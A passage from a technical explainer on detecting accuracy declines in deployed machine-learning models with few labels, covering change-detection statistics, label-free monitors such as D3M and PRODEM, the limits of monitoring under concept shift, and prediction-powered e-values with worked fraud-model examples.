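| 300 (30 days) | about 1,300 |
| 500 (50 days) | about 420 |
| 1,000 (100 days) | about 280 |
| 3,650 (one year) | about 220 |
| old rate known | 207 |

With 200 labels from before the change, the total evidence against a constant error rate of 20% is only 200 × 0.0367 = 7.3 nats. More labels at the new rate cannot add to it, because they fit a constant 20% perfectly. With a year of labels from before the change, not knowing the old rate delays detection by only a day or two in this calculation.

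Shekhar and Ramdas give an explicit condition that looks far more demanding. For repeated confidence sequences and a change of size Δ, their guarantee on the delay requires at least

64·ln(64/(Δ²α)) / Δ²

labels before the change. With Δ = 0.1 and α = 1/10,000, this is 6,400 × 17.97, or about 115,000 labels. At ten labels a day, collecting them would take more than 31 years. With every prediction labelled and α = 1/1,000,000, it would take about 145 days.

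This condition is sufficient for the theorem's guarantee on the order of magnitude of the delay, but the detector may still work well when the condition fails. The factor 64 comes from convenient inequalities in the proof, so 115,000 is not an estimate of how much data a detector needs. Saha and Ramdas's condition for a late change is much weaker. It requires the number of labels to be much larger than ln γ, which is only 9.2 when γ is 10,000. Their result concerns a different detector and holds only in the limit of very large γ, so it gives no exact number either, but it suggests that the problem itself doesn't require such a long record.

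The guarantee also gives the delay only up to an unspecified constant factor, so one cannot convert it into a number of days. In place of D, it uses the divergence between the new distribution and the closest one whose error rate is within Δ/2 of the old rate. In the running example, this is the divergence between error rates of 20% and 15%, which is 0.0090 nats, about a fifth of D (0.0444). Shekhar and Ramdas's result requires no minimum record if the auditor knows the range of acceptable old rates.

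### Checking more often after an error

The limit described so far is on the number of labels, so the auditor could detect a change sooner by collecting labels faster when they matter most. During a long good period, most checks only confirm that nothing has changed. Taposh Banerjee and Venugopal Veeravalli developed this idea in 2013 as data-efficient quickest change detection. Their detector pauses sampling for a while when the evidence points against a change and samples continuously when it points towards one.

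In a simple version for the running example, the auditor checks every prediction until a correct one would take the CUSUM score below zero, then resets the score to zero and skips 297 predictions before checking again. While the error rate is 10%, each burst of checking lasts three labels on average, so the auditor checks about 3 in every 300 predictions, the same 1% budget as before.

The score goes through the same steps as in an ordinary CUSUM, with pauses in between. The threshold of 5.7 therefore still gives an average run length of 10,000 labels, or 1,000 days. The alarm still comes about 110 labels after the change, but those labels now arrive much faster. After the change, about one burst in ten raises the score to the threshold, so the auditor typically goes through nine pauses before the alarm. The total delay is about 2,700 predictions, or about three days instead of 11, plus at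 most 297 predictions if the change comes at the start of a pause.

The saving depends on how quickly the auditor can check cases. The last burst requires about 80 consecutive checks within two hours, and the auditor must know each answer before deciding whether to check the next case. If the answers arrive at the end of the day, the auditor can't react until the next day, and if a chargeback takes weeks, most of the saving is lost.

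*Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) extends the idea to several kinds of check with different costs. For a deployed model, an expensive check might be an expert's full investigation and a cheap one a quick look by a junior reviewer. The detector uses the best check while the score is zero or higher, and switches to cheaper ones, or to none, when the score is negative. A limit on the number of cheap checks in a row ensures that the detector returns to the best one. The owner can choose the settings so that the detector uses each kind of check for no more than a set share of the time before the change.

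The detector's worst-case delay provably exceeds that of a CUSUM that always uses the best check by at most a constant that does not depend on the alarm threshold. The theory assumes independent observations with known distributions before and after the change. In simulations with bell-shaped data and equal use of a better and a worse check, the detector was faster than one that chose between them by coin toss, but slower than a CUSUM that always used the better check.

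A constant can still be large when labels are scarce. In the running example, the pauses add roughly 2,800 predictions to the delay, while a CUSUM with every case labelled needs 214 in total. Lubenia and Banerjee note that the best trade-off often comes from using the better check at least half of the time, far more often than a 1% label budget allows.

A later paper by Lubenia and Banerjee, *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026), removes the need to know the distribution after the change. The owner specifies a range of possible changes for each kind of check and designs the detector for the hardest one to detect in that range. In a simulated example with three kinds of check and a change at observation 50, the detector used the best check six times before the change, while a CUSUM that used only that check used it 49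 times. Their detection delays were similar. This was a single run, and the detector also used the two cheaper checks, so it made some check on about 55% of occasions on average.

### How long the next label takes

Pausing creates a delay of its own, because nothing tells the auditor about a change that happens during a pause. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, gives a lower bound on this cost. If b is the label budget before the change and the auditor chooses when to check from earlier labels alone, the worst-case delay is at least about

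ln A / D + 1/b

predictions, where A sets the limit on false alarms. The formula is again a first-order approximation. The 1/b arises because a change can come immediately after a check. With one check every 100 predictions, the next comes 99 predictions after the one it missed, and until then the auditor learns nothing.

With A = 1,000,000, the bound in the running example is 311 + 100 = 411 predictions, or about 10 hours. This is much lower than 21 days because the budget limits checks only while the model is performing well, so the auditor may check every case after the change. The simple rule with pauses of 297 predictions takes about seven times as long as the bound. Cao leaves open whether any rule can attain the bound.

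A long average run length alone is not enough for this bound, because it still allows false alarms to cluster at the start. Cao's counterexample is a rule that makes a random choice at launch. In the running example, it would raise an alarm at the first prediction with probability 99%, and otherwise check every case forever with a threshold 100 times higher. Its average label use is 1% and its average run length is long enough, but if it raises no alarm at the first prediction, it never has to wait for a label. Cao therefore requires the probability of a false alarm in the first m predictions to be at most m/A, the same limit that e-detectors satisfy. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* gives a more extreme example, in which evidence of the change cannot accumulate at any steady rate, yet a rule with the required average run length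 has a delay of at most two observations.

### Letting the inputs decide when to check

Every input is available without a label, so the auditor could use a change in the inputs to decide when to start checking. Cao proposes a rule that compares the average input in successive blocks with its usual value. If one block looks unusual, the auditor checks every case in the next block. Only the resulting labels can trigger an alarm, so a harmless change in the inputs cannot trigger one by itself. When a harmful change also shifts the inputs, this rule removes the wait of 1/b to first order. Cao proves this for normally distributed inputs whose average moves by a fixed amount.

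If the harmful change does not alter the input distribution, monitoring the inputs does not help, and the 1/b bound applies to every rule. Cao therefore also gives a hybrid that splits the budget between checks prompted by inputs and checks prompted by earlier labels.

Cao tested the input-based rule on artificial data and two prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. As the label budget shrank, the rule's detection delay stayed nearly constant, while rules based on labels alone became slower. But some input changes are harmless. For a model that predicted incomes in California, the average inputs in Washington, DC, and in South Dakota were about equally unusual, yet the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. After harmless changes, the input-based rule still selected almost every input for labelling. The budget limits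 labelling only before the inputs change, so an owner who can't pay for such a surge needs a separate cap.

An earlier method, MLDemon (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022), limits how far the labelling rate can rise or fall. It uses an anomaly signal, a number that increases when recent inputs or model outputs look unusual. In most of the paper's experiments, the signal came from comparing the model's last 75 confidence scores with the 75 before. MLDemon ranks each new value of the signal among all earlier ones and shortens the interval between checks when the rank is high. The label budget determines the shortest interval. The longest depends on how large an error in the accuracy estimate the owner will tolerate, so some checks continue even when the signal is low. If the owner only wants to know whether accuracy is above a threshold, MLDemon also checks less often when the estimate is far from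 that threshold.

Ginart and colleagues compared MLDemon with checks at regular intervals and with Request-and-Reverify, a method that asks for labels only when the anomaly signal crosses a threshold. They used eight data streams of 1,000 to 20,000 cases, including spam filtering, rain forecasts and recognition of increasingly masked faces. On each stream they measured the trade-off between labels and monitoring error in three ways. MLDemon scored best in 19 of the 24 comparisons and was at most 22% worse than the best method in the other five. Request-and-Reverify was on average 62% worse than the best method. When both methods used the same small number of labels, MLDemon's average error in estimating accuracy was about 20% lower than Request-and-Reverify's.

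In theory, MLDemon's gain over regular checks is more modest. The analysis assumes that the data change gradually, by at most Δ from one case to the next. Under this assumption, MLDemon and regular checks have the same worst-case performance up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better. Request-and-Reverify has no useful worst-case guarantee, because its anomaly signal may not respond when accuracy falls. If accuracy follows a random walk, MLDemon improves on regular checks by only a constant factor in estimating accuracy, but by more in deciding whether accuracy is above a threshold.

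These results do not directly give a detection delay. Ginart and colleagues measured errors in the estimated accuracy, or in the decision about the threshold, averaged over the whole stream, and they did not control the average run length. They also assumed that experts answer at once and are always right. The theory is informative only for gradual changes, not for a sudden doubling of the error rate. The labelling rate in the experiments was at most 15%. MLDemon based each estimate on the latest 15 labels, which are too few to reliably distinguish a 10% error rate from a 20% one.

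The auditor can also distribute labels unevenly across cases instead of over time. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli (2026) divides a batch into groups, samples some cases with higher probability, and corrects the estimate for the unequal sampling. This gives a more precise estimate of the error rate from the same number of labels, although poorly chosen probabilities can reduce the gain.

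## Monitoring from inputs and predictions alone, and the changes it misses

In the running example, 990 of each day's 1,000 predictions never receive a true label, but the auditor can see their inputs and the model's outputs immediately. A label-free monitor uses these inputs and outputs but no new labels. Most such monitors still need labelled cases from before launch to learn how the model's errors relate to its inputs. They then assume that some part of this relationship still holds, which nobody can check without new labels.

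### Counting the cases that look like errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses an error predictor, an auxiliary model that estimates from the input how wrong the deployed model was. Estimating the error can be easier than finding the right answer. If the deployed model does badly on one group of customers, for example, the error predictor only has to recognise that group.

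The error predictor can be fairly inaccurate, because the monitor only uses it to flag cases whose predicted error is above a threshold. The owner sets the threshold using labelled cases from before launch, choosing the value that catches the most errors while keeping false flags, meaning cases the model got right, below 20% of all flagged cases. In tests on four datasets, including house prices and credit risk, thresholds that met this limit existed even though the error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors.

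Suppose that in the running example, where the error rate is 10%, the monitor flags 9% of cases before launch. Wrong predictions account for 7.5 percentage points of the flagged share and correct predictions for 1.5, so the monitor misses errors in 2.5% of cases. Suppose the error rate then doubles to 20%, while the monitor still flags three quarters of the errors and false flags stay at 1.5% of cases. The flagged share rises to 16.5%. Subtracting the 1.5% of false flags known from before launch gives 15%, a lower limit on the true error rate.

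The monitor raises an alarm when this lower limit, averaged since launch and reduced by a margin for chance, exceeds the error rate before launch plus a tolerance. A more sensitive version replaces that error rate with the rate of errors that the monitor caught before launch, which is 7.5% here. Both versions cap the lifetime probability of a false alarm if the average share of false flags since launch never exceeds its level before launch. Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held in only about half of their experiments, though the violations were small, often less than one percentage point. Adding the excess to the alarm threshold would restore the guarantee, but the owner can't measure it without labels.

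Because the rule averages over the whole time since launch, a long good record delays the alarm, just as it does for the running-risk monitor that uses labels. The margins add to the delay. With 10,000 labelled cases from before launch and 95% confidence for each limit, the paper's intervals give two margins of about 1.4 points each, so the average share of caught errors must rise by at least 2.7 of the 7.5 points, even with a tolerance of zero. After a good year, that takes about seven months. With 1,000 labelled cases, the two margins add up to 8.6 points, which is more than the full 7.5-point rise, so the alarm never sounds.

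The reported tests used shorter records. In the largest test, Amoukou and colleagues left part of the data out of training, such as most cases with a high value of one feature, and gradually brought it back after launch. They counted a shift as harmful if the same test with true labels would have raised an alarm. Their monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

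One study used US census data to train a model for each state to predict incomes in 2014, then applied it to other states and later years. The new data began at case 3,300, and the alarm came on average at case 3,727, a delay of 427 cases. In the running example, that many cases arrive in about ten hours, during which the auditor would check only four. But the monitor detected only 48% of the harmful shifts.

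### Using the model's own uncertainty

A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, so the owner can use its uncertainty instead of a separate error predictor. Solozobov describes one such tool, NannyML's Confidence-Based Performance Estimation, as the main open-source method in industry for monitoring performance without labels. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) combine this use of uncertainty with a sequential test, and study models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled inputs after launch. Such models can cope with some shifts, but they can also collapse and give the same answer to every input.

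The monitor computes one minus the probability of the model's most probable answer, and flags the case if the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold, chosen using about 1,000 labelled cases from before launch, balances missed errors against false flags. The monitor recalculates the threshold after every model update, because some updates raise the model's confidence on every case.

For simple right-or-wrong errors, the following equation always holds:

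error rate = flagged share − false flags + missed errors.

Before the change in the running example, this is 9% − 1.5% + 2.5% = 10%. After launch the monitor can observe only the flagged share. It subtracts the old 1.5% of false flags and ignores the missed errors, which gives a lower limit of 7.5%. The limit is valid exactly when

false flags now ≤ false flags before launch + missed errors now,

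with both current quantities averaged since launch. This is the assumption that Schirmer and colleagues make. It is weaker than the assumption Amoukou and colleagues need, because missed errors can offset extra false flags. In the example, false flags could rise from 1.5% to 4% without invalidating the limit, as long as the monitor still missed 2.5%. But for right-or-wrong errors, the assumption only restates that the limit is valid. It gives the owner no way to tell in advance which shifts will satisfy it, and Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking it requires a labelled stream.

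In the experiments, the alarm went off when the lower limit exceeded the error rate before launch by more than 5 percentage points plus a margin. On test photos with severe artificial noise, it went off in fewer than 25 steps, each a batch of images, for all the adaptive models in the main comparison. The monitor correctly raised no alarm on clean photos, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also detected a collapse that the researchers had deliberately caused.

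Schirmer and colleagues ran the monitor by Amoukou and colleagues on the same streams. It raised a false alarm on clean photos for one of the five adaptation methods and missed the severe noise for three. Its assumption failed in nearly every test. The monitor did worse than Amoukou and colleagues had reported, but they designed it for models that don't change after launch.

The uncertainty-based monitor has the opposite weakness. Its assumption failed throughout the severe-noise test for the one model that did not adapt, and most deployed models do not adapt. It also missed severe shifts for methods that adapt only a network's last layer. It detected those shifts once Schirmer and colleagues replaced uncertainty with an input's distance from typical examples of each class. A model's owner would need labelled tests to learn which measure suits that model.

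### Disagreement among models that fit equally well

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well and still give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, treat such disagreement as a warning sign. Their monitor, D3M, requires a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores instead of a single one, so that it can generate alternative predictions without training more models. It works as follows:

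1. Before launch, take a batch of inputs from the original data and generate 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it. Record the largest share of the batch on which any set differs from the deployed model's predictions.
2. Repeat this for 1,000 batches to find the normal range of that number.
3. After launch, compute the same number for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it falls in the top 5% or 10% of the normal range.

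The false-alarm rate applies to each batch. With one batch a day and a 10% level, a false alarm would come every ten days on average. An average run length of 1,000 days between false alarms requires a threshold set at the top 0.1% of the reference values. Only one of the 1,000 values lies in that range, which is too few to set the threshold reliably.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the true rule, which gives each input its correct label, does not change. This rule fits the old data well, and the deployed model errs whenever it disagrees with the rule. A rise in errors on new inputs therefore implies a rise in disagreement with at least one model that fits the old data well, as long as the true rule is among the models considered.

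Disagreement between the deployed model and other models that fit the old data can rise without a rise in errors. Amoukou and colleagues give an example in which the inputs move to a region where the deployed model is always right but the other models are wrong. They also tested Detectron, an earlier monitor based on disagreement, on health survey data. With 3,000 unlabelled cases, Detectron detected 98% of the harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own monitor detected 63% of the harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms.

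Nguyen and colleagues prove that a large enough rise in disagreement implies more errors, but no real shift can produce a rise that large. The proof requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the models' error on the old data and κ is an upper limit on the distance between the old and new input distributions. By the definition of that distance, the probability of any event, including disagreement between two models, can change by at most κ. Their separate guarantee of few false alarms covers only shifts in which no well-fitting model disagrees more with the deployed one. Whether D3M ignores other harmless shifts therefore has to be tested by experiment.

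The most informative experiment used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model used about 900 features to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues first trained the model on older records and used D3M to monitor it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Its performance clearly fell, and D3M raised alarms.

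The first result is good evidence that D3M can tolerate ordinary drift over several years. The second comes from an easier test, because 0.8% of the younger patients died compared with 7.8% of the oldest. All the competing methods also detected this shift, including those that only compare input distributions.

On three public benchmarks with known declines, D3M detected between 69% and 99% of the declines from 50 unlabelled cases, and at least 99% from 200. These figures are optimistic because they include only runs in which the false-alarm rate on the original data was below 10%, and because the researchers chose the settings that best detected these particular shifts. A model's owner can't do that without knowing what the next shift will look like.

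### PRODEM: a second model that learns a fraud model's errors

Many fraud labels arrive months late, so banks have a strong reason to want monitoring that doesn't need labels. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes PRODEM, a system from the payment company Mastercard. Fraud models in production have to be fast and easy to explain, so they are usually collections of decision trees. PRODEM adds a larger neural network, the meta-model, which receives the same payment data and estimates the probability that the fraud model is wrong. The meta-model also learns to reproduce the fraud model's scores, which is meant to help it find the parts of the data where the fraud model is weak.

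The fraud model is trained on the first months of data, and the meta-model is trained on the errors that the fraud model makes in the months after that. The meta-model therefore learns how the fraud model fails on newer payments, not only on data like the fraud model's training set. Because errors are rare, the training gives more weight to cases that the meta-model predicts poorly.

PRODEM then treats every payment with a high enough predicted error as a mistake. If the fraud model flagged such a payment, PRODEM counts a false positive, and if the fraud model let it through, PRODEM counts a missed fraud. From these counts it estimates three quantities and compares each with a baseline. An alarm goes off in any of these cases:

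- the share of fraud value caught falls below 0.75 times its baseline
- the ratio of false positives to true positives exceeds 1.25 times its baseline
- the number of false positives exceeds 1.25 times its baseline.

The published formula for the share of fraud value caught divides by the total value of all true frauds, which the bank doesn't know until the labels arrive. To use this first rule before then, the bank would also have to estimate that total.

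The fixed ratios do not control the average run length. Suppose the meta-model predicts 30 false positives on a normal day. Random variation alone would push the count above 1.25 times that number on about 9% of days. Over a month, the expected count is 900, and a 25% rise by chance is practically impossible. Monthly totals would therefore avoid most of these false alarms, but the bank would have to wait until the end of the month. Solozobov criticises PRODEM's monthly resolution as too coarse for decisions that banks make daily or weekly.

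Sethi and colleagues tested PRODEM on two datasets from a payment network, one of which covered nine months with more than three million card transactions a month. They report that PRODEM identified failing models before the labels arrived, and significantly better than statistical comparisons of the inputs and recent drift detectors. It also detected rises in false positives, which matter to banks because honest customers have their payments declined. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the tests, and Solozobov notes that the paper gives no bounds on the error of the estimates. The results are a good reason to try the method, but a bank would have to measure PRODEM's false-alarm rate on its own past data.

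### Detecting any change in text or images

Some owners can't say in advance what a harmful change would look like, especially when the model writes text. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a monitor that learns what to look for while it runs. It needs a small calibration set from before the change, but no labels for it.

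At each step, an algorithm studies the past stream, guesses when a change may have happened, and constructs a score that should be higher after the change than before it. It must fix this score before it sees the next case. The payoff of the bet is

L = 1 + λ · (score of the new case − average score of the calibration set),

where λ is a small stake. The monitor then adds up restarted bets in the same way as the e-detectors above. Their guarantee on the average run length would carry over if the calibration average were exact. With a finite calibration set, it holds only in the limit as the set grows. Zhou and colleagues used 30 examples and found that the average run length was still long enough in their tests. With so few examples, an owner should repeat this check on older data, because the average of a yes-or-no score can easily be 9 percentage points off.

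One version of the monitor uses a language model to generate yes-or-no questions. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned the ambiance from 52% to 88%. The language model soon generated a question about whether a review mentioned the ambiance, and this version detected the change faster than any other except a benchmark that knew the true change. On photographs of birds, averaging this version with one based on numerical representations of the images gave the fastest detection.

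The third test shows why such an alarm is hard to interpret. A hospital system in San Francisco used an AI scribe to draft clinical notes, and the monitor detected a known software update from the drafts and the clinicians' corrections. The questions it had learned indicated that clinicians restructured the notes less often and removed less unnecessary content after the update. Many rheumatologists also said the notes had improved. The alarm was correct, since the stream had changed, but the error rate had probably not risen. The method is useful for finding unannounced updates, but someone still has to judge whether each change is harmful.

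### When only the right answers change

All of these monitors share a limitation that better design can't remove. Consider a model that approves payments:

- Before: it approves 1,000 payments a day, and 100 of them are fraudulent.
- After: it approves 1,000 payments a day with the same features and scores, and 200 of them are fraudulent.

The error rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, but the inputs, predictions, confidence scores and disagreement with other models have the same distribution as before. So does any other number computed from them.

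A label-free monitor decides when to raise an alarm from the inputs, the model's outputs, data stored before launch and perhaps some random numbers. If only the right answers change, all of these have the same distribution as they would without the change, so the probability of an alarm on any given day is also the same. If the monitor has a lifetime false-alarm probability of 5%, the chance that it ever raises an alarm is still at most 5%. If it instead has an average run length of 1,000 days before a false alarm, it may eventually raise an alarm, but it would have been just as likely to do so without the change. Collecting a million more unlabelled payments would not help, because the change does not affect their distribution either.

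In the worked example for the error predictor, the monitor would still flag 9% of cases and report an error rate of at least 7.5%. That statement is true when the error rate is 20%, but it is of no use to the owner. The guarantee against false alarms also still holds, because it does not cover missed changes. D3M fails for a related reason. After a concept shift, the new true rule may not fit the old data, so it may not be among the models that D3M compares. Nguyen and colleagues state that their theory assumes the right answers do not change.

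Sethi and colleagues present PRODEM as a way to handle both covariate shift and concept shift. But the meta-model's estimate depends only on a payment's features, so its average can't change if the features keep the same distribution. PRODEM can help with a new kind of fraud when the fraudsters also change the mix of payments, for instance by making more purchases in a category where the fraud model was already weak. Many real changes do alter the mix, but the size of that effect need not match the size of the harm, and fraudsters who imitate ordinary customers try to keep it small.

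The argument applies only to monitors that use inputs and outputs alone. Clinicians' corrections to AI notes and customers' complaints depend partly on whether the model was right, so they can reveal a concept shift, but a monitor that uses them is using imperfect labels.

### The advantage when the inputs change

Label-free monitors can detect a decline in accuracy very quickly when a change in the inputs causes it. In the earlier fraud example, the model is wrong on 5% of domestic payments and 30% of foreign ones. Suppose an error predictor has learned these two rates. The table compares the holiday season, when more payments are foreign, with a case where fraudsters imitate ordinary domestic purchases.

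| | Before | More foreign payments | Imitated domestic payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign share | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Average predicted error | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| True error rate | 10% | 20% | 20% |

In the holiday season, each payment provides evidence about the foreign share. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a 60% and a 20% share is 0.38 nats per payment, compared with 0.044 nats per label for the doubled error rate. With one false alarm per million predictions, the first-order formula gives a delay of 13.8 / 0.38 = 36 payments, or about 52 minutes. The auditor checks only one payment in 100, so the alarm would usually come before any payment made after the change is labeled. The CUSUM that uses labels takes 11 days.

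The monitor is this fast only if it watches the right feature and the model's error rates for domestic and foreign payments stay the same. If foreign payments had meanwhile become easier to judge and the model now erred on only 13.3% of them, the true error rate would still be 10%, but the average predicted error would be 20%. An owner who treated predicted errors as true ones would then replace a model that was working as well as before. It is safer to let a label-free alarm trigger extra label checks, as in Cao's input-based rule, and to keep some random checks to catch concept shifts.

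## Correcting predicted errors with a few true labels

In the running example, the auditor can get 1,000 guesses a day from an error predictor about where the model was wrong, but only ten certain answers from true labels. The guesses come immediately, but they may be biased, and they do not change when only the right answers change. A prediction-powered method uses the guesses on all cases and corrects their bias with the few true labels.

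### Correcting an average

After the error rate has doubled to 20%, the earlier error predictor catches three quarters of the errors and wrongly flags 1.5% of cases. In 20 days it flags 3,300 of 20,000 predictions, or 16.5%. The auditor has labelled 200 of these predictions and can compare the predictor's guess with the true label on each. Typically, 10 of the 200 are errors that the predictor missed and 3 are false flags. The flagged share is therefore too low by (10 − 3)/200, or 3.5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 16.5% + 3.5% = 20%.

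Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give the general form. The estimate is the average over all cases of

f + (y − f) · ξ/π,

where f is the predicted error, y is the true error, ξ is 1 for a labelled case and 0 for any other, and π is the probability that the auditor labels the case. With π = 1%, each labelled case counts 100 times, because it also stands for the 99 that nobody checked. If π is the same for every case, this is the estimator of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

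The estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are. Their quality affects only its precision. The variance for n cases is

(1/n) · (Var(y) + E[(y − f)² · (1/π − 1)]),

so the estimate is precise when the guesses are close to the true errors. For the 20 days above, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Error predictor | Standard error |
|---|---|
| none (200 labels alone) | 2.8 points |
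| always guesses that the model was right | 3.2 points |
| catches three quarters of errors, 1.5% false flags | 1.8 points |
| perfect | 0.3 points |

With the predictor in the third row, 200 labels are as informative as about 485 would be on their own. The useless predictor in the second row makes the estimate slightly worse than it would be from the labels alone.

The correction also works when fraudsters imitate ordinary domestic purchases and only the right answers change. In the earlier example, the average predicted error stays at 10% while the true error rate rises to 20%. The labelled cases show the 10-point difference, so the corrected estimate is again right on average. However, its standard error is 2.9 points, no better than with labels alone. A prediction-powered method can therefore detect a concept shift, but the predicted errors do not help it do so sooner.

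### Correcting a bet

Checking a corrected average every day raises the risk of a false alarm, as it would with any other average. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) solve this in *Prediction-Powered E-Values* by applying the correction to each bet instead of to the average.

In the running example, the ticket for one case pays

e(loss) = 1 + λ · (loss − 0.10),

where the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and λ is the stake. A stake of 1.11 gives the payoffs used so far, 2 for a wrong prediction and 0.89 for a right one. The stake can be anything from 0 to 10. At 10, a single right prediction would cost the gambler everything.

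The prediction-powered version works as follows:

1. Before a case arrives, the auditor fixes the stake, the error predictor and the rule for the labelling probability π.
2. When the case arrives, the error predictor gives its guess f, and the auditor makes a random draw to decide whether to label the case.
3. If the auditor does not label it, the wealth is multiplied by e(f), the payoff for the predicted loss.
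4. If the auditor labels it, the wealth is multiplied by e(f) + [e(y) − e(f)]/π.

The expected payoff is the same as if the auditor had labelled every case. With probability π, the correction adds [e(y) − e(f)]/π to the payoff, and otherwise it adds nothing. On average it therefore adds e(y) − e(f), and

e(f) + e(y) − e(f) = e(y).

Because the guess cancels out, the expected value of e(y) is 1 if the error rate is still 10%. The game then remains fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is still at most 1 in 20. This argument requires that the auditor know π and that the random draw not depend on the true answer, but the error predictor can be inaccurate.

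Without the correction, errors in the predictions can cause a false alarm. Suppose the true error rate is 10% but the error predictor flags 16% of cases. If the auditor treated these predictions as true labels, with a stake of 1.11, the logarithm of the wealth would grow by about 12 a day. The wealth would pass one million in little more than a day, giving the auditor strong but false evidence that the model had got worse.

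The auditor can keep updating the error predictor with new labels, because the predictor has to stay fixed only until the next case. In standard prediction-powered inference, the auditor has to train the predictor on separate data first. Csillag and colleagues used both methods to estimate the share of people in a health survey who had diabetes, with labels for about 1% of them. Their method, which updates the predictor, gave a narrower interval than standard prediction-powered inference or labels alone. Treating the predictions as correct gave an interval that did not contain the true share.

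### From a test to a change detector

Any procedure that needs only valid e-values also works with the corrected ones. An e-detector can therefore add up restarted prediction-powered bets as it does ordinary ones. The detector's average run length is now counted in predictions, because a new bet starts at every prediction. At 1,000 predictions a day, guaranteeing an average run length of at least 1,000 days requires a threshold of 1,000,000.

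If the old error rate is unknown, the auditor can apply the same correction to repeated confidence sequences, which trigger an alarm when no single error rate lies in all of them. Before the correction, the bet against each possible rate θ multiplies its stake by 1 + λ · (loss − θ). Each corrected sequence still excludes the true rate with probability at most α, so the guarantee on the average run length still holds.

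Zhang and colleagues apply the correction to the running risk instead.

### Why few labels force small bets

The gambler's wealth must never become negative, because the limit on false alarms fails for a gambler who can go into debt. The correction makes this possible. Let a be the lowest payoff of the ordinary ticket and b the highest. The worst case is a labelled prediction that the error predictor flags as wrong but that turns out to be right. The corrected payoff is then

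b + (a − b)/π = [a − (1 − π) · b]/π.

This is at least zero only if

π ≥ 1 − a/b.

For the ticket that pays 2 or 0.89, the condition is π ≥ 1 − 0.89/2, or about 56%. An auditor who labels 1% of cases cannot use this ticket. The only solution is a smaller stake, which brings the two payoffs closer together. With a = 1 − 0.1λ and b = 1 + 0.9λ, the condition becomes

λ ≤ π/(1 − 0.9π).

At π = 1%, the largest stake is 0.0101, about a thousandth of the full range and 1/110 of the original 1.11. A predicted error now multiplies the wealth by 1.009, and a predicted success multiplies it by 0.999.

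Even a perfect error predictor is slow with such small bets. At a 20% error rate, the logarithm of the wealth grows by

0.2 × ln 1.00908 + 0.8 × ln 0.99899 = 0.0010

per prediction, or 1.0 per day. To reach ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 takes about 14 days. The same first-order formula gives 21 days for labels alone. If the auditor knew that the predictor was perfect and used its guesses as true labels with full stakes, the formula would give 311 predictions, or less than eight hours. The rest of the 14 days is the price of protection against a bad predictor.

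A larger label budget allows a larger stake. The table uses the same formula, assuming a perfect error predictor and one false alarm per 1,000 days.

| Label budget | Largest stake | Delay with perfect error predictor | Delay with labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 13.8 days | 20.7 days |
| 5% | 0.052 | 2.8 days | 4.9 days |
| 10% | 0.110 | 1.4 days | 2.6 days |
| 50% | 0.909 | 0.3 days | 0.6 days |

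In this example, a perfect error predictor shortens the delay by a third to a half at every label budget, but five times as many labels shorten it far more.

As with labels alone, these figures overstate an actual e-detector's delay, especially when the bets are small. Each prediction changes a bet's value by less than 1%, so thousands of restarted bets grow together and add to the sum. With a perfect error predictor and 1% labels, the sum would reach 1,000,000 about 7 days after a change at launch, compared with 13 days using labels alone. If the change came after 100 days of good performance, the prediction-powered sum would need less than three days, because bets this small lose little while the model does well, and the older ones keep most of their value.

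Repeated confidence sequences lack this advantage because each sequence must exclude a rate on its own. If the same change occurred after 100 days, detecting it with a perfect error predictor would take about 16 days.

A real error predictor makes mistakes, and the correction multiplies their effect by 100. At the largest stake, labelling an error that the predictor missed doubles the wealth, but labelling a false flag reduces the wealth of every bet to zero. If 1.5% of cases are false flags, an auditor who labels ten cases a day finds one about every seven days, so the largest stake is unusable in practice. With half that stake, a labelled false flag removes half of the wealth, but the gains from correctly flagged errors are also halved.

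Csillag and colleagues prove that their e-values grow almost as fast as if every case had a label, provided the predictions are close to the truth. The comparison assumes the same stakes in both cases, but an auditor with every label could bet 110 times as much, so the result does not mean that a good error predictor is nearly as useful as labelling every case.

### The forest-cover experiments

Csillag and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts which type of forest covers a piece of land. They labelled about 0.5% of cases at random. A second model predicted the first model's errors, and they retrained this second model whenever a new label arrived. The null hypothesis was that the error rate never exceeds the rate on validation data by more than a tolerance, for example 5 percentage points. They rejected this hypothesis when the wealth reached 20.

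To simulate a decline, they switched some of the true labels to wrong ones. The share of switched labels rose with the square of time, from zero at the start to 100% halfway through the stream. They compared the corrected test with two alternatives:

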